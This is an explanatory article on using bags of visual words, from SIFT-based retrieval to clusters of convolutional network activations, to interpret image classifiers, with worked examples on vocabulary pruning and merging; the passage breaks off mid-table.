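# Bags of visual words as a tool for interpreting deep image classifiers

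## Visual words in image retrieval, and what a trained image network offers in their place

A bag of visual words describes an image by how often each of a fixed set of small visual patterns occurs in it. Each pattern, or visual word, is a group of similar-looking image patches, and the full set is the vocabulary, which many papers call a "codebook" or "dictionary". Computer-vision researchers developed the method in the early 2000s to search and sort pictures. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks compute internally, now also use it. They build the vocabulary from a network's activations to describe which patterns in an image the network responds to.

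The idea of visual words comes from text retrieval. A search engine can represent a document by how many times each word occurs in it and ignore the order, so that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same description. This loses the grammar, but documents on the same subject tend to share words, and a computer can compare counts very quickly. Text is already divided into words, but an image is a grid of pixel values, and two photographs of the same window almost never contain an identical patch. A retrieval system therefore has to construct visual words before it can count them.

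### From patches to counts

The classical method begins by choosing regions of the image. A detector searches for places it would probably find again if the camera moved, such as corners or blobs of high contrast. Some systems skip the detector and take patches at regular intervals.

Each region then needs a local descriptor, a list of numbers that describes it. The standard choice for over a decade was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, described in full in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004). SIFT takes a 16×16 grid of sample points around the centre of the region and computes the gradient at each point, which is the direction in which brightness rises fastest and how steeply it rises. It measures these directions relative to the dominant direction in the region, so rotating the photograph changes the descriptor little. It then divides the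 grid into 4×4 cells and adds up the gradient strengths in each cell for each of eight directions, giving more weight to points near the centre of the region. Sixteen cells with eight directions each give 128 numbers.

Two more steps make the descriptor robust to lighting. Scaling the 128 numbers to unit length cancels a change in contrast, and capping each at 0.2 before scaling again keeps a few strong edges from dominating. An edge can also move by up to four sample points and still count in the same cell, so the descriptor tolerates some change in viewpoint. Lowe chose the layout by testing how well descriptors from a surface tilted by 50 degrees could be matched against a database of 40,000. Accuracy rose as the layout grew to 4×4 cells with eight directions, but finer layouts could do worse because they were more sensitive to distortion. A 500×500 photograph typically yields about 2,000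 SIFT descriptors.

Clustering turns this mass of descriptors into a vocabulary. The usual algorithm is k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, *K*, and the algorithm starts from *K* provisional centres, often chosen at random. It assigns every descriptor to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the descriptors assigned to it, and repeats both operations until the assignments settle. The procedure reduces the total squared distance

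$$\sum_i \lVert f_i - c_{a(i)} \rVert^2$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is a descriptor and *c<sub>a(i)</sub>* the centre of its cluster. Each of the *K* final centres stands for one visual word. A larger *K* cuts the space of descriptors more finely, so that each word covers a narrower range of appearances.

A new image goes through the same detector and descriptor, and each of its descriptors receives the label of the nearest centre. This is called hard assignment; soft assignment would spread each descriptor over several words by weight. The bag of visual words is a list of *K* counts, one for each word, and does not record where the words occur in the image.

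### Searching films and sorting photographs

Sivic and Zisserman applied this scheme to feature films in *Video Google* (2003). They wanted a user to be able to outline an object in one frame and retrieve the other shots containing it, about as fast as a web search returns pages. *SIFT Meets CNN* (Zheng, Yang and Tian, 2016) recounts that systems of the 1990s mostly used one global description of colour or texture per image, which worked poorly when the lighting changed or objects were partly hidden. Other earlier systems could match objects by comparing descriptors directly, but visual words let Sivic and Zisserman do most of the matching in advance. They clustered about 200,000 descriptors from 48 shots of *Run Lola Run*, roughly a tenth of the film, into about 6,000 words for corner-like regions and 10,000 for high-contrast blobs.

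Replacing a descriptor with its nearest visual word discards detail, so they checked whether this hurt the search. They took 164 frames showing 19 locations and used each frame to search for the others from the same location. The ranking was perfect for 17 of the 19 locations, and they report that the search performed no worse than comparing descriptors directly. Searching about 4,000 frames sampled from a film took a tenth of a second.

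For their final film results, Sivic and Zisserman supplemented word counts with two techniques from text search, word weighting and a list of excluded words. They also re-ranked the frames by whether matching words lay near one another, which restores some of the spatial information that a bag lacks. One query then returned 33 frames of *Run Lola Run*, 31 of which contained the object. They reused the vocabulary unchanged on *Groundhog Day*, where a query returned 73 frames, 53 of them correct, with the first mistake at rank 27. The vocabulary therefore worked on a film that had not been used to build it, although Sivic and Zisserman did not claim that one vocabulary would suit all images.

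A year later Csurka, Dance and colleagues, in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, used the counts to classify photographs by content. Their 1,776 images fell into seven classes: faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books. They used a vocabulary of 1,000 words, since increasing it to 2,500 improved accuracy only slightly, and trained two standard classifiers on the counts. Naive Bayes, which treats every word in an image as independent evidence for a class, misclassified 28% of images. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates classes by the widest margin, misclassified 15%. These are good results for a method that ignores where things are in the picture, though accuracy varied by class. The support vector machine recognised 98% of the faces but also labelled 34% of the phones as faces, which Csurka and colleagues attributed to the large number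 of faces in the training set.

K-means finds only a local optimum, so different starting centres can give different visual words, and it does not determine how many words there should be. Csurka and colleagues ran it repeatedly and kept the vocabulary that classified best. They were not trying to find a "correct" clustering, and they warned that a word need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eye" or "car wheel". This is harmless for a classifier but a problem for someone who wants to read the words as an explanation.

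### What a convolutional network computes

Zheng and colleagues date the turn away from SIFT to 2012, when the convolutional neural network AlexNet beat the previous best results in the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin. These networks learn their own descriptors. Their layers run in sequence, each taking a three-dimensional block of numbers and computing another. The first block is the input image, with a height, a width and three colour values per pixel.

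A convolutional layer contains many small filters, commonly 3×3. The layer slides each filter across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position, usually followed by a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero. The outputs of one filter form a grid, called a channel or feature map. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, its channel measures the same thing at every position. Pooling layers shrink the grid by replacing each small block of values, such as 2×2, with its maximum or average. *Lecture 5* of Stanford's computer-vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) explains that convolution and pooling extract features while respecting the two-dimensional layout of the image, and fully connected layers at the end predict the scores.

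The network produces one score, or logit, per class, which expresses the evidence for that class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. During training, an optimisation procedure uses labelled images to adjust all the weights until the correct class tends to receive the highest score. No engineer decides what a given filter should detect. Lowe could explain each of the 128 numbers in a SIFT descriptor, but researchers have to work out what a learned channel means after training.

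### A grid of descriptors

In a layer whose output has height *H*, width *W* and *D* channels, the channel values at one position form a list of *D* numbers, the activation vector at that position. The layer therefore supplies *H*×*W* local descriptors of length *D*. *Bags of Local Convolutional Features for Scalable Instance Search* (Mohedano, McGuinness and colleagues, 2016) treats the output of VGG-16, a widely used network with 16 weight layers, in this way. With an input of 224×224 pixels, the last group of convolutional layers in VGG-16 has 14×14 positions and 512 channels, which makes 196 descriptors of 512 numbers each. A single pass through the network produces all of them without a separate detector.

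Clustering and counting then proceed as before. Mohedano and colleagues used this method for retrieval and compared it with simply summing the activation vectors over the image. The approaches performed about equally well on two collections of building photographs. On a harder collection of video frames, where the objects sought are often small and off-centre, global search with visual words reached a mean average precision of 0.323, against 0.156 for the best of the summed versions (the measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct images rank near the top). Activations from a network trained for classification can evidently provide useful visual words for retrieval, a quite different task.

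How much of the image does one of these descriptors describe? The receptive field is the part of the image that can influence an activation, and its width follows from the design of the network. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the formula

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

for a network with a single path from input to output, where *k<sub>l</sub>* is the width of the filter in layer *l* and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the stride, the number of positions by which the filter in layer *i* moves at each step. Two convolutions of width 3, a pooling layer of width 2 and stride 2, and another convolution of width 3 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10 pixels. Deep networks reach much further. By the calculations of Araujo and colleagues, the receptive field at the final feature map is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 483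 in ResNet-50, a later network with 50 layers. Neighbouring positions in that map of VGG-16 have fields only 32 pixels apart, so they share most of their content. ResNet-50 commonly takes images 224 pixels wide, and on that measure its last descriptors are hardly local at all.

The nominal width overstates the case, however. A pixel near the middle of the field can affect the activation along many paths through the layers, and a pixel at the edge along very few. With filters of width 2 and four layers, for instance, the five pixels in a one-dimensional field have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the influence approaches a bell curve as such layers accumulate. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. For *n* layers with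 equal weights and filters of width *k*, the standard deviation of the curve is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers of width 3 have a nominal field of 41 pixels, but the influence within it has a standard deviation of under 4 pixels, so nearly all of it comes from the middle 15 pixels or so. The nominal field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the effective field grows only with the square root of that number. The proof covers simplified networks, but Luo and colleagues measured nearly the same shape in networks with random weights and a nonlinear function. They also found that the effective field grows during training, so its size in a finished classifier has to be measured.

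Vision transformers, the other main family of image classifiers, produce a similar grid of vectors. The standard design cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and converts each into a vector. Each layer then uses an operation called attention to update every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all patches. These vectors can also serve as descriptors, but from the first attention layer onwards each can depend on the whole image, and the design doesn't guarantee that a vector will still mainly describe its own patch. Many vision transformers also have an extra vector that belongs to no patch and is used for the final classification.

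### Feature visualisation

Interpretability researchers have another way to study the same activations, which is to make an image instead of collecting patches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, credit the core idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Feature visualisation searches for the image *x* that most strongly activates a chosen part of the network:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \bigl[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\bigr]$$

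Here *a*(*x*) is the activation of interest, which may be the value of a channel at one position, the value of a channel across all positions, or the logit of a class. *R*(*x*) is a penalty on unnatural images, for example on large differences between neighbouring pixels, and *λ* sets its strength. The search usually starts from random noise. Each step calculates how a small change to every pixel would alter the objective, then changes the pixels to raise it. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 such steps for most of their pictures. Without the penalty or some other constraint, the search tends to end in high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph.

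Olah and colleagues preferred to visualise a class by maximising its logit rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to suppress the evidence for the other classes. The resulting image then shows what those classes lack.

Feature visualisation and visual words are both used to study what a network responds to. In feature visualisation, the researcher first chooses a target, such as a channel or a logit, and an optimiser constructs an image for it. With visual words, the researcher chooses a collection of real images and a layer, and clustering determines which groups of activation vectors to explain.

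## Building a vocabulary from a network's own activations

Before clustering activation vectors, the researcher chooses which layer to use, which images to put through the network, how many vectors to keep, and whether to rescale them. Each choice affects which visual words the clustering produces.

### From activation vectors to counts

The layer that supplies the activations limits how large a pattern a word can describe. In VGG-16, the receptive-field formula gives widths of 44, 100 and 212 pixels after the third, fourth and fifth pooling layers. These are about a fifth, a little under half, and almost all of the width of a 224-pixel image.

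The images determine which patterns recur often enough for k-means to form a cluster around them. If all the images show cars, every word can represent some aspect of cars or their surroundings. Car wheels may share a cluster with other round objects if the same number of words has to cover a thousand classes. A vocabulary is therefore specific to the network, layer and image collection used to build it.

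Neighbouring receptive fields overlap, so the vectors are partly redundant and a sample is usually enough. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took 100 random vectors per image from a VGG-16 layer that has 196 positions for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Mohedano and colleagues used three million vectors in total for their collection of video frames.

Both groups then scaled each activation vector to length one. A vector's length reflects how strongly the channels respond overall, and its direction reflects the proportions between their responses. After scaling, the squared distance between two vectors at an angle *θ* is 2(1 − cos *θ*), so distance depends only on direction. Mohedano and colleagues also removed correlations between the channels and then rescaled the vectors a second time.

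The clustering step is ordinary k-means. Wang and colleagues used a variant called k-means++, which spreads the starting centres across the data and so makes a poor local optimum less likely. The formulas below follow Gidaris, Bursuc and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations by Predicting Bags of Visual Words*, with slightly different symbols. Let *f<sub>u</sub>*(*x*) be the activation vector at position *u* of image *x*, with *U* positions per image, and let *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>K</sub>* be the centres of the *K* words. K-means looks for the centres that minimise

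$$\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{u=1}^{U} \min_{k} \lVert f_u(x) - c_k \rVert^2$$

over the collection of images *X*. Once the centres are fixed, each position receives the label of its nearest word:

$$q_u(x) = \arg\min_{k} \lVert f_u(x) - c_k \rVert^2$$

The bag of visual words then counts the positions that carry each label:

$$y_k(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathbf{1}\bigl[q_u(x) = k\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The counts add up to *U*, so dividing by *U* turns them into proportions. A common variant records only whether each word occurs. An image can contain at most *U* different words, so with a 14×14 grid and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, more than 99% of the entries are zero.

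As a small example, suppose a layer has two channels and a 2×2 grid, and earlier clustering has produced two words, with centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Position | Activation vector | Scaled to length one | Squared distance to word 1 | Squared distance to word 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Top right | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
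| Bottom left | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom right | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Word 1 occurs once and word 2 three times, so the bag is (1, 3), or (0.25, 0.75) as proportions.

The example also shows why scaling matters. The two vectors in the top row have the same proportions, but the one on the right is twice as strong. Before scaling, they are 5 units apart, and the vector at top left is closer to both vectors in the bottom row (4.5 and 3.6 units). K-means could easily have separated the two top-row vectors, which are identical after scaling.

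Counting the words discards their positions, but a researcher can also keep the grid of labels, which Mohedano and colleagues call an assignment map. The map shows where each word occurs in the image, and the researcher can use it to build a bag for any rectangle of the image without running the network again.

### Testing the words as part detectors

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used photographs of vehicles to test whether these clusters correspond to anything a person would recognise. Other researchers had looked for single channels that detect object parts. Wang and colleagues suspected that a classifier represents a part such as a wheel by the joint activity of many channels, and that clustering would reveal these patterns. They called the resulting words "visual concepts".

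They used a VGG-16 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and did not retrain it. Their images showed cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains. They cropped out each vehicle, resized the crop so that its shorter side was 224 pixels, and clustered the vectors from the fourth pooling layer, which has 512 channels. They built a separate vocabulary for each class because they expected a single class to give a clearer view of the network's internal representations. After they merged similar clusters, each vocabulary held roughly 200 words.

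Each word served as a detector, registering a detection at every position where the activation vector lay within a threshold distance of the word's centre. A detection was correct if it fell within 56 pixels of a hand-labelled location. Average precision, calculated by varying the threshold, is high when a detector finds most of the true locations with few false alarms. The detectors were run only on cropped vehicles, so most of the possible false alarms were on other parts of the same vehicle, which are harder to tell from a wheel, for example, than a patch of grass is.

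The first set of labels marked four to seven types of keypoint per class, such as wheels and headlights. Wang and colleagues had combined the left and right versions of each keypoint, since a local patch is too small to distinguish them. For each keypoint, they reported the word that detected it best. They compared this word with the best single channel, using the strength of its response as the detection score, and with support vector machines trained on labelled keypoints. The table gives the mean average precision over the keypoints of each class.

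| Class | Best single channels | Best words | Supervised detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Motorbike | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Bicycle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Bus | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Train | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Aeroplane | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Words beat single channels in all six classes, though the gain for trains and aeroplanes is small. These results are averages, and scores vary widely between keypoints. The best word for car wheels scored 0.92, close to the supervised detector's 0.97, but the best channel reached 0.86. For headlights, the best word scored 0.41 and the supervised detector 0.76, so the layer contained much more information about headlights than any single word captured.

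K-means forms the words without labels, but picking the best word for each keypoint requires them. Using labels this way gives both unsupervised methods an advantage they would not have in practice. This advantage probably does not explain the gap between the two methods, since there were 512 channels to choose from and only about 200 words.

Keypoints cover little of a vehicle, and most words had no keypoint to match. Wang and colleagues therefore had people label parts densely across about 10,000 images, with 35 parts for cars. On these labels, the best words for car parts averaged 0.53, while the best channels averaged 0.36. The gap was similar for motorbikes (0.67 against 0.53) and smaller for bicycles (0.83 against 0.75).

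### What the words depended on

Scaling the vectors to length one was essential for the words. Wang and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the direction of an activation vector carries the visual information and its length does not. Scaling made almost no difference to single channels, whose score on car keypoints fell from 0.38 to 0.37.

The best layer depended mainly on the size of the part. Words from the fourth and fifth pooling layers did about equally well on car keypoints overall (0.45 and 0.47), but those from the fifth were better on windscreens (0.61 against 0.51) and worse on wheels (0.83 against 0.92). Words from the third pooling layer did worse, presumably because their receptive fields were too small to take in a whole part. Someone who knows in advance which parts matter can pick a layer to suit them, but someone exploring would need to look at several, because a poor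 match in one doesn't mean that the network lacks the pattern.

Many words were specific to a viewpoint. Wang and colleagues sorted the car images into five groups, from front to rear, and scored each keypoint on the viewpoint where detection worked best. The averages rose to 0.58 for channels, 0.67 for words and 0.78 for supervised detectors. Taking the best viewpoint would raise any method's score somewhat, but the size of the increase supports what they saw in the clusters, where a word tends to represent something like "wheel seen from the side" and the same wheel seen at an angle can belong to another word.

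There were several times as many words as labelled parts, so finding the best word for each part revealed little about the other words. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked which parts each word detected. Many words scored poorly on any single part but well on a set of two to four, usually because those parts look alike, even though the labels separate them by their place in the car's structure. One word responded to both the side and front windows of cars. Another responded to the lower edge of the car against the ground, on either the side body or the front bumper.

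Other words matched only the background, such as sky in the aeroplane vocabulary and railway tracks or trees in the train vocabulary. These words could help someone check a classifier, since a network that recognises trains partly by their tracks may fail on a train in a museum. However, the clusters show only that the layer responds consistently to tracks, not whether the classifier's score for "train" depends on that response. A few more words had no obvious interpretation, which Wang and colleagues attributed to limitations of the clustering algorithm and of the network's features.

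Several words also often corresponded to different regions of the same part, and combining them raised average precision by a mean of 0.25. In the 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues developed this into a voting scheme in which nearby words are used together to predict where a part lies. It detected parts better than both support vector machines and deep networks trained for the task, and it also outperformed deep networks when other objects hid much of the vehicle. The scheme depends on the words' relative positions, which a plain bag of words discards.

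Finally, Wang and colleagues judged by eye how similar the patches within each word looked. They estimated that roughly 70% of words were visually "tight", compared with roughly 30% of channels. In their published examples, averaging the 500 best-matching patches produced a sharper image for a word than for a channel, which supports this estimate.

Some of this difference comes from how the two groups of patches are chosen. Patches close to a word's centre must have similar proportions across all 512 channels, while the top patches for a channel need only a high value in that channel. Patches that match on more channels tend to look more alike. The result is useful to anyone who wants groups of patches that are easy to name, but it is weaker evidence that the network treats each group as a unit.

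### Search and training with activation words

Retrieval researchers have tested activation words on much larger and more varied collections than six kinds of vehicle. Mohedano and colleagues built vocabularies of 25,000 words and used them to search two collections of buildings, before and after adding 100,000 unrelated photographs from Flickr. With the added photographs, mean average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.51 on the Oxford collection and from 0.70 to 0.42 on the Paris one. It fell much less, from 0.68 to 0.63 and from 0.80 to 0.71, for a method that sums weighted activation vectors without assigning them to words. Mohedano and colleagues speculate that the added photographs came from a different distribution and would need a larger vocabulary.

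Hard assignment also causes a problem for interpretation, because it labels every activation vector, even one that is far from every centre. Applying a car vocabulary to a photograph of a kitchen will label parts of the kitchen as wheels, windscreens or whichever visual words have the nearest centres. The distance to the chosen centre gives some indication of a poor match, and Wang and colleagues used it in their threshold, but a plain count does not record it.

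Mohedano and colleagues also compared a bag built from the whole query image with one built only from the positions inside a box around the object they were looking for. Using the box raised the score on the Oxford buildings from 0.65 to 0.74, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.30 on the video frames, where the objects were much smaller. They suggest that many of the searches on video frames had succeeded because of the objects' surroundings. A match between two bags can therefore come from the context as well as the object.

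A visual vocabulary can be built without clustering. Siméoni, Avrithis and Chum (2019), in *Local Features and Visual Words Emerge in Activations*, treated each channel of the last convolutional layer as a visual word. In each channel, they located compact regions of high activation and recorded each region's position, shape and strength, with the channel's number as its only label. To compare two photographs, they paired regions in one with regions from the same channel in the other, then searched for a shift and stretch that aligned the most pairs. They re-ranked the top 100 search results by the number of aligned pairs.

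With a VGG-16 trained only on ImageNet, this raised mean average precision from 0.448 to 0.511 on the medium-difficulty version of a revised Oxford collection. On the corresponding Paris collection, where the starting score was much higher, it rose only from 0.657 to 0.662. Networks tuned for retrieval generally gained less, and in a few cases their scores fell by about 0.01.

Siméoni and colleagues blamed the losses on two properties of channels. A layer has only 512 or 2,048 of them, which makes for a small vocabulary. The channels are also strongly correlated: one may respond to several kinds of pattern, and several may respond to the same pattern. To limit double counting, the researchers kept only the strongest of any overlapping regions in the database images. They concluded that channels are not the ideal replacement for a vocabulary, though channels worked well enough to improve a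 search. One advantage of channels over clusters is that several can be active at the same position, so a patch that shows a window frame and a brick wall can count as both.

Gidaris and colleagues used activation words to train a network without human labels. They started with a network trained only to predict how far an image had been rotated, clustered its activation vectors into a vocabulary (20,000 words in the ImageNet experiments), and computed a bag for each image. They then trained a second network, starting from random weights, to predict the original image's bag from a cropped and recoloured version. To do this well, the second network must recognise patterns despite the changes and predict which words belong to the part that the crop removed.

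The second network learned considerably more than the first. Gidaris and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its best layer. Accuracy on ImageNet was 62.5% for the second network after two rounds of training, compared with 52.5% for the rotation network and 76.0% for a network trained with labels. In tests on a smaller collection, bags worked better as targets than a single cluster label for the whole image (71.5% against 65.4%). Adding coarse position information to the bags didn't help.

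A bag of activation words preserves much of what distinguishes one image from another, but that doesn't mean a person can interpret the words. Gidaris and colleagues also tried starting from an untrained network with random weights. After four rounds, each building a new vocabulary, accuracy on another collection reached 61.5%, compared with 52.3% for the rotation network. The first vocabulary was useful as a training target, but there is little reason to expect its words to mean much to a person.

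### Groups of channels or single neurons?

Wang and colleagues concluded from their work on vehicles that, in general, groups of channels rather than single channels encode the parts of objects. Many interpretability researchers came to a similar view after repeatedly finding "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. (A neuron is a single unit of a layer, but in a convolutional network researchers usually treat a whole channel as one neuron.) The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If that is right, studying neurons one at a time is a poor way to find out what a network represents, and researchers need a method that recovers patterns across many neurons,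 such as clustering or a sparse autoencoder.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on image classifiers and language models, that this evidence had been misread. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find the original examples. When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata has retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car.

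Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to both cats and cars because they share a V shape, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The same article quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

VGG-16 and InceptionV1 both date from 2014, so the messy channels that Wang and colleagues saw may partly reflect how people built networks at the time. This is uncertain because the two architectures differ and Cammarata's most striking result concerns the last layer, while Wang and colleagues mostly worked with an intermediate one. Still, their estimate that only 30% of channels were visually tight should be checked before anyone applies it to current classifiers.

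The rest of the recent evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. The more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies the related model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and reports that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant role, while some are genuinely polysemantic.

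In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic also studied language models, but they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron they describe, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, since software and scripture have little in common, but it adds the same name to the output in both contexts.

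They also found that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests how the 2015 and 2026 results could both be right, since a neuron can have a clear meaning of its own even when it takes several to identify a particular fact or object part. For example, a channel that responds to any curved dark rim is easy to describe, but it would be a mediocre wheel detector if it also responded to headlights and wheel arches. In Wang and colleagues' test, it would do worse than a visual word that combines the rim with a hub and spokes.

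The number of neurons is a separate difficulty. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which removes one argument for replacing neurons with those features. But a sparse description can still involve many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Someone still has to summarise these neurons, even if each one is readable.

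A visual word summarizes an image patch, since one label stands for a pattern across hundreds of channels. To test whether interpreting an image classifier requires such summaries, researchers could repeat the 2015 keypoint comparison on the retrained InceptionV1. If the best single channels in that network detected wheels and headlights as well as the best visual words did, clustering would add much less.

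## Reducing the vocabulary to words that recur

The vocabulary that k-means first produces is usually too large for a person to interpret. To interpret one word, someone has to look at a sample of its patches, decide what they have in common and check for exceptions. This is feasible for 50 words but hardly for the 25,000 that Mohedano and colleagues used in retrieval.

Many visual words add little. K-means can often lower its total squared distance by placing several centres where there are many vectors, so a common pattern such as a wheel can end up as several nearly identical words. A lawn in one photograph can supply enough similar vectors to form a word that no other image contains. Other words, such as those for plain surfaces, occur in almost every image and so do little to distinguish them.

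### Stop lists and inverse document frequency

Text search engines often use a stop list to ignore words like "the", which occur in most documents. Sivic and Zisserman did the same with visual words in *Video Google*, removing the most frequent 5% and the least frequent 10%. The most frequent words appeared at many places in a frame and caused false matches. Sivic and Zisserman chose the cut-offs by trial, to reduce false matches and the size of the search index while keeping enough of the vocabulary.

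Sivic and Zisserman, in *Efficient visual search of videos cast as text retrieval* (2009), later measured the effect of removing frequent words. They searched *Groundhog Day* for six objects with a vocabulary of 16,000 words. Mean average precision was 0.66 with no stop list, 0.72 when they removed the most frequent 10% of words, and 0.65 when they removed 20%. The 1,600 words in the best stop list accounted for about 1.25 million of the film's 3.2 million word occurrences. The results suggest that a stop list can help until it starts to remove useful words, but six queries are too few to establish 10% as a general rule.

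Inverse document frequency is a gentler remedy, which gives common words less weight instead of deleting them. The standard formula replaces the count of word *i* in image *d* with

$$t_i = \frac{n_{id}}{n_d}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

where *n<sub>id</sub>* is the number of times the word occurs in the image, *n<sub>d</sub>* the total number of words in the image, *N* the number of images in the collection and *N<sub>i</sub>* the number that contain the word. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency. It is zero for a word that occurs in every image, and about 4.6 for a word that occurs in ten images out of a thousand. In the 2003 test on 164 frames, this weighting improved the ranking only slightly over plain word frequencies. The average normalised rank, on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random, fell from 0.0153 to 0.0132.

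The weighting suits search better than interpretation. Two frames that share a rare word may well show the same object, so a search engine should give that word a high weight. Someone explaining how a classifier recognizes cars is more interested in words that many car images share. If the collection contains only cars, a wheel that appears in nearly all of them gets almost no weight, even if the classifier depends on it. Computing *N<sub>i</sub>* over images of many classes avoids this problem, but rare words still get the highest weights.

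### Merging similar clusters

Near-duplicate words are merged rather than deleted, because deleting one of two wheel words would lose the wheels assigned to it. A greedy algorithm finds the two closest cluster centres, replaces them with their average (weighted by the number of vectors in each cluster), recalculates the distances and repeats until no two centres are closer than a chosen threshold. It is called greedy because it makes the best available merge at each step and never undoes one.

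An alternative is to choose the merge that least increases the total squared distance. For clusters with *n<sub>a</sub>* and *n<sub>b</sub>* vectors and centres *c<sub>a</sub>* and *c<sub>b</sub>*, the increase is

$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,\lVert c_a-c_b\rVert^2$$

This penalty depends on the sizes of the two clusters as well as the distance between them. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, the fraction is close to the size of the smaller one, so absorbing a small cluster carries a small penalty even when the two look rather different.

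This example uses ten photographs of cars and a vocabulary of six words. Each photograph has a 4×4 grid of labelled positions. The last column uses natural logarithms.

| Word | Images that contain it | Document count | Inverse document frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wheel in sunlight | 1–6 | 6 | 0.51 |
| 2. Wheel in shade | 5–9 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 3. Clear windscreen | 1–5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 4. Windscreen with reflections | 4–7 | 4 | 0.92 |
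| 5. Road surface | 1–10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6. Photographer's logo | 3 | 1 | 2.30 |

Suppose the algorithm merges the two wheel words and the two windscreen words. The merged wheel word has a document count of 9 rather than 11, because images 5 and 6 contain both versions. The merged windscreen word has a count of 7. A further rule then requires a word to occur in at least two images, which removes the logo.

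The next table gives the word counts of two images at each stage. Cosine similarity is 1 when two images contain the words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words.

| Vocabulary | Image 3 | Image 7 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six words | (4, 0, 3, 0, 7, 2) | (0, 5, 0, 3, 8, 0) | 0.64 |
| Wheel, windscreen, road, logo | (4, 3, 7, 2) | (5, 3, 8, 0) | 0.97 |
| Wheel, windscreen, road | (4, 3, 7) | (5, 3, 8) | 0.998 |

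At first the two images share only the road surface, although both show a wheel and a windscreen. The merges correct this. Dropping the logo then makes the images almost indistinguishable and leaves two positions in image 3 without a label. Assigning those positions to the nearest remaining word would restore the total to 16 but would count the logo as something else, such as road. Inverse document frequency would instead have given the logo more weight. After the merges, its two occurrences in image 3 would have a combined weight of 4.6 (before dividing by the 16 positions), compared with 0.4 for the four wheel patches.

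Running k-means with fewer words from the start would be simpler than merging. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2015 study of vehicle parts. They started with 512 words, one for each channel in the layer, and merged them greedily. They also ran k-means with smaller numbers of words. The table gives average precision on car keypoints.

| Vocabulary | Mean of all keypoints | Wheel | Headlight | Rear light |
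|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
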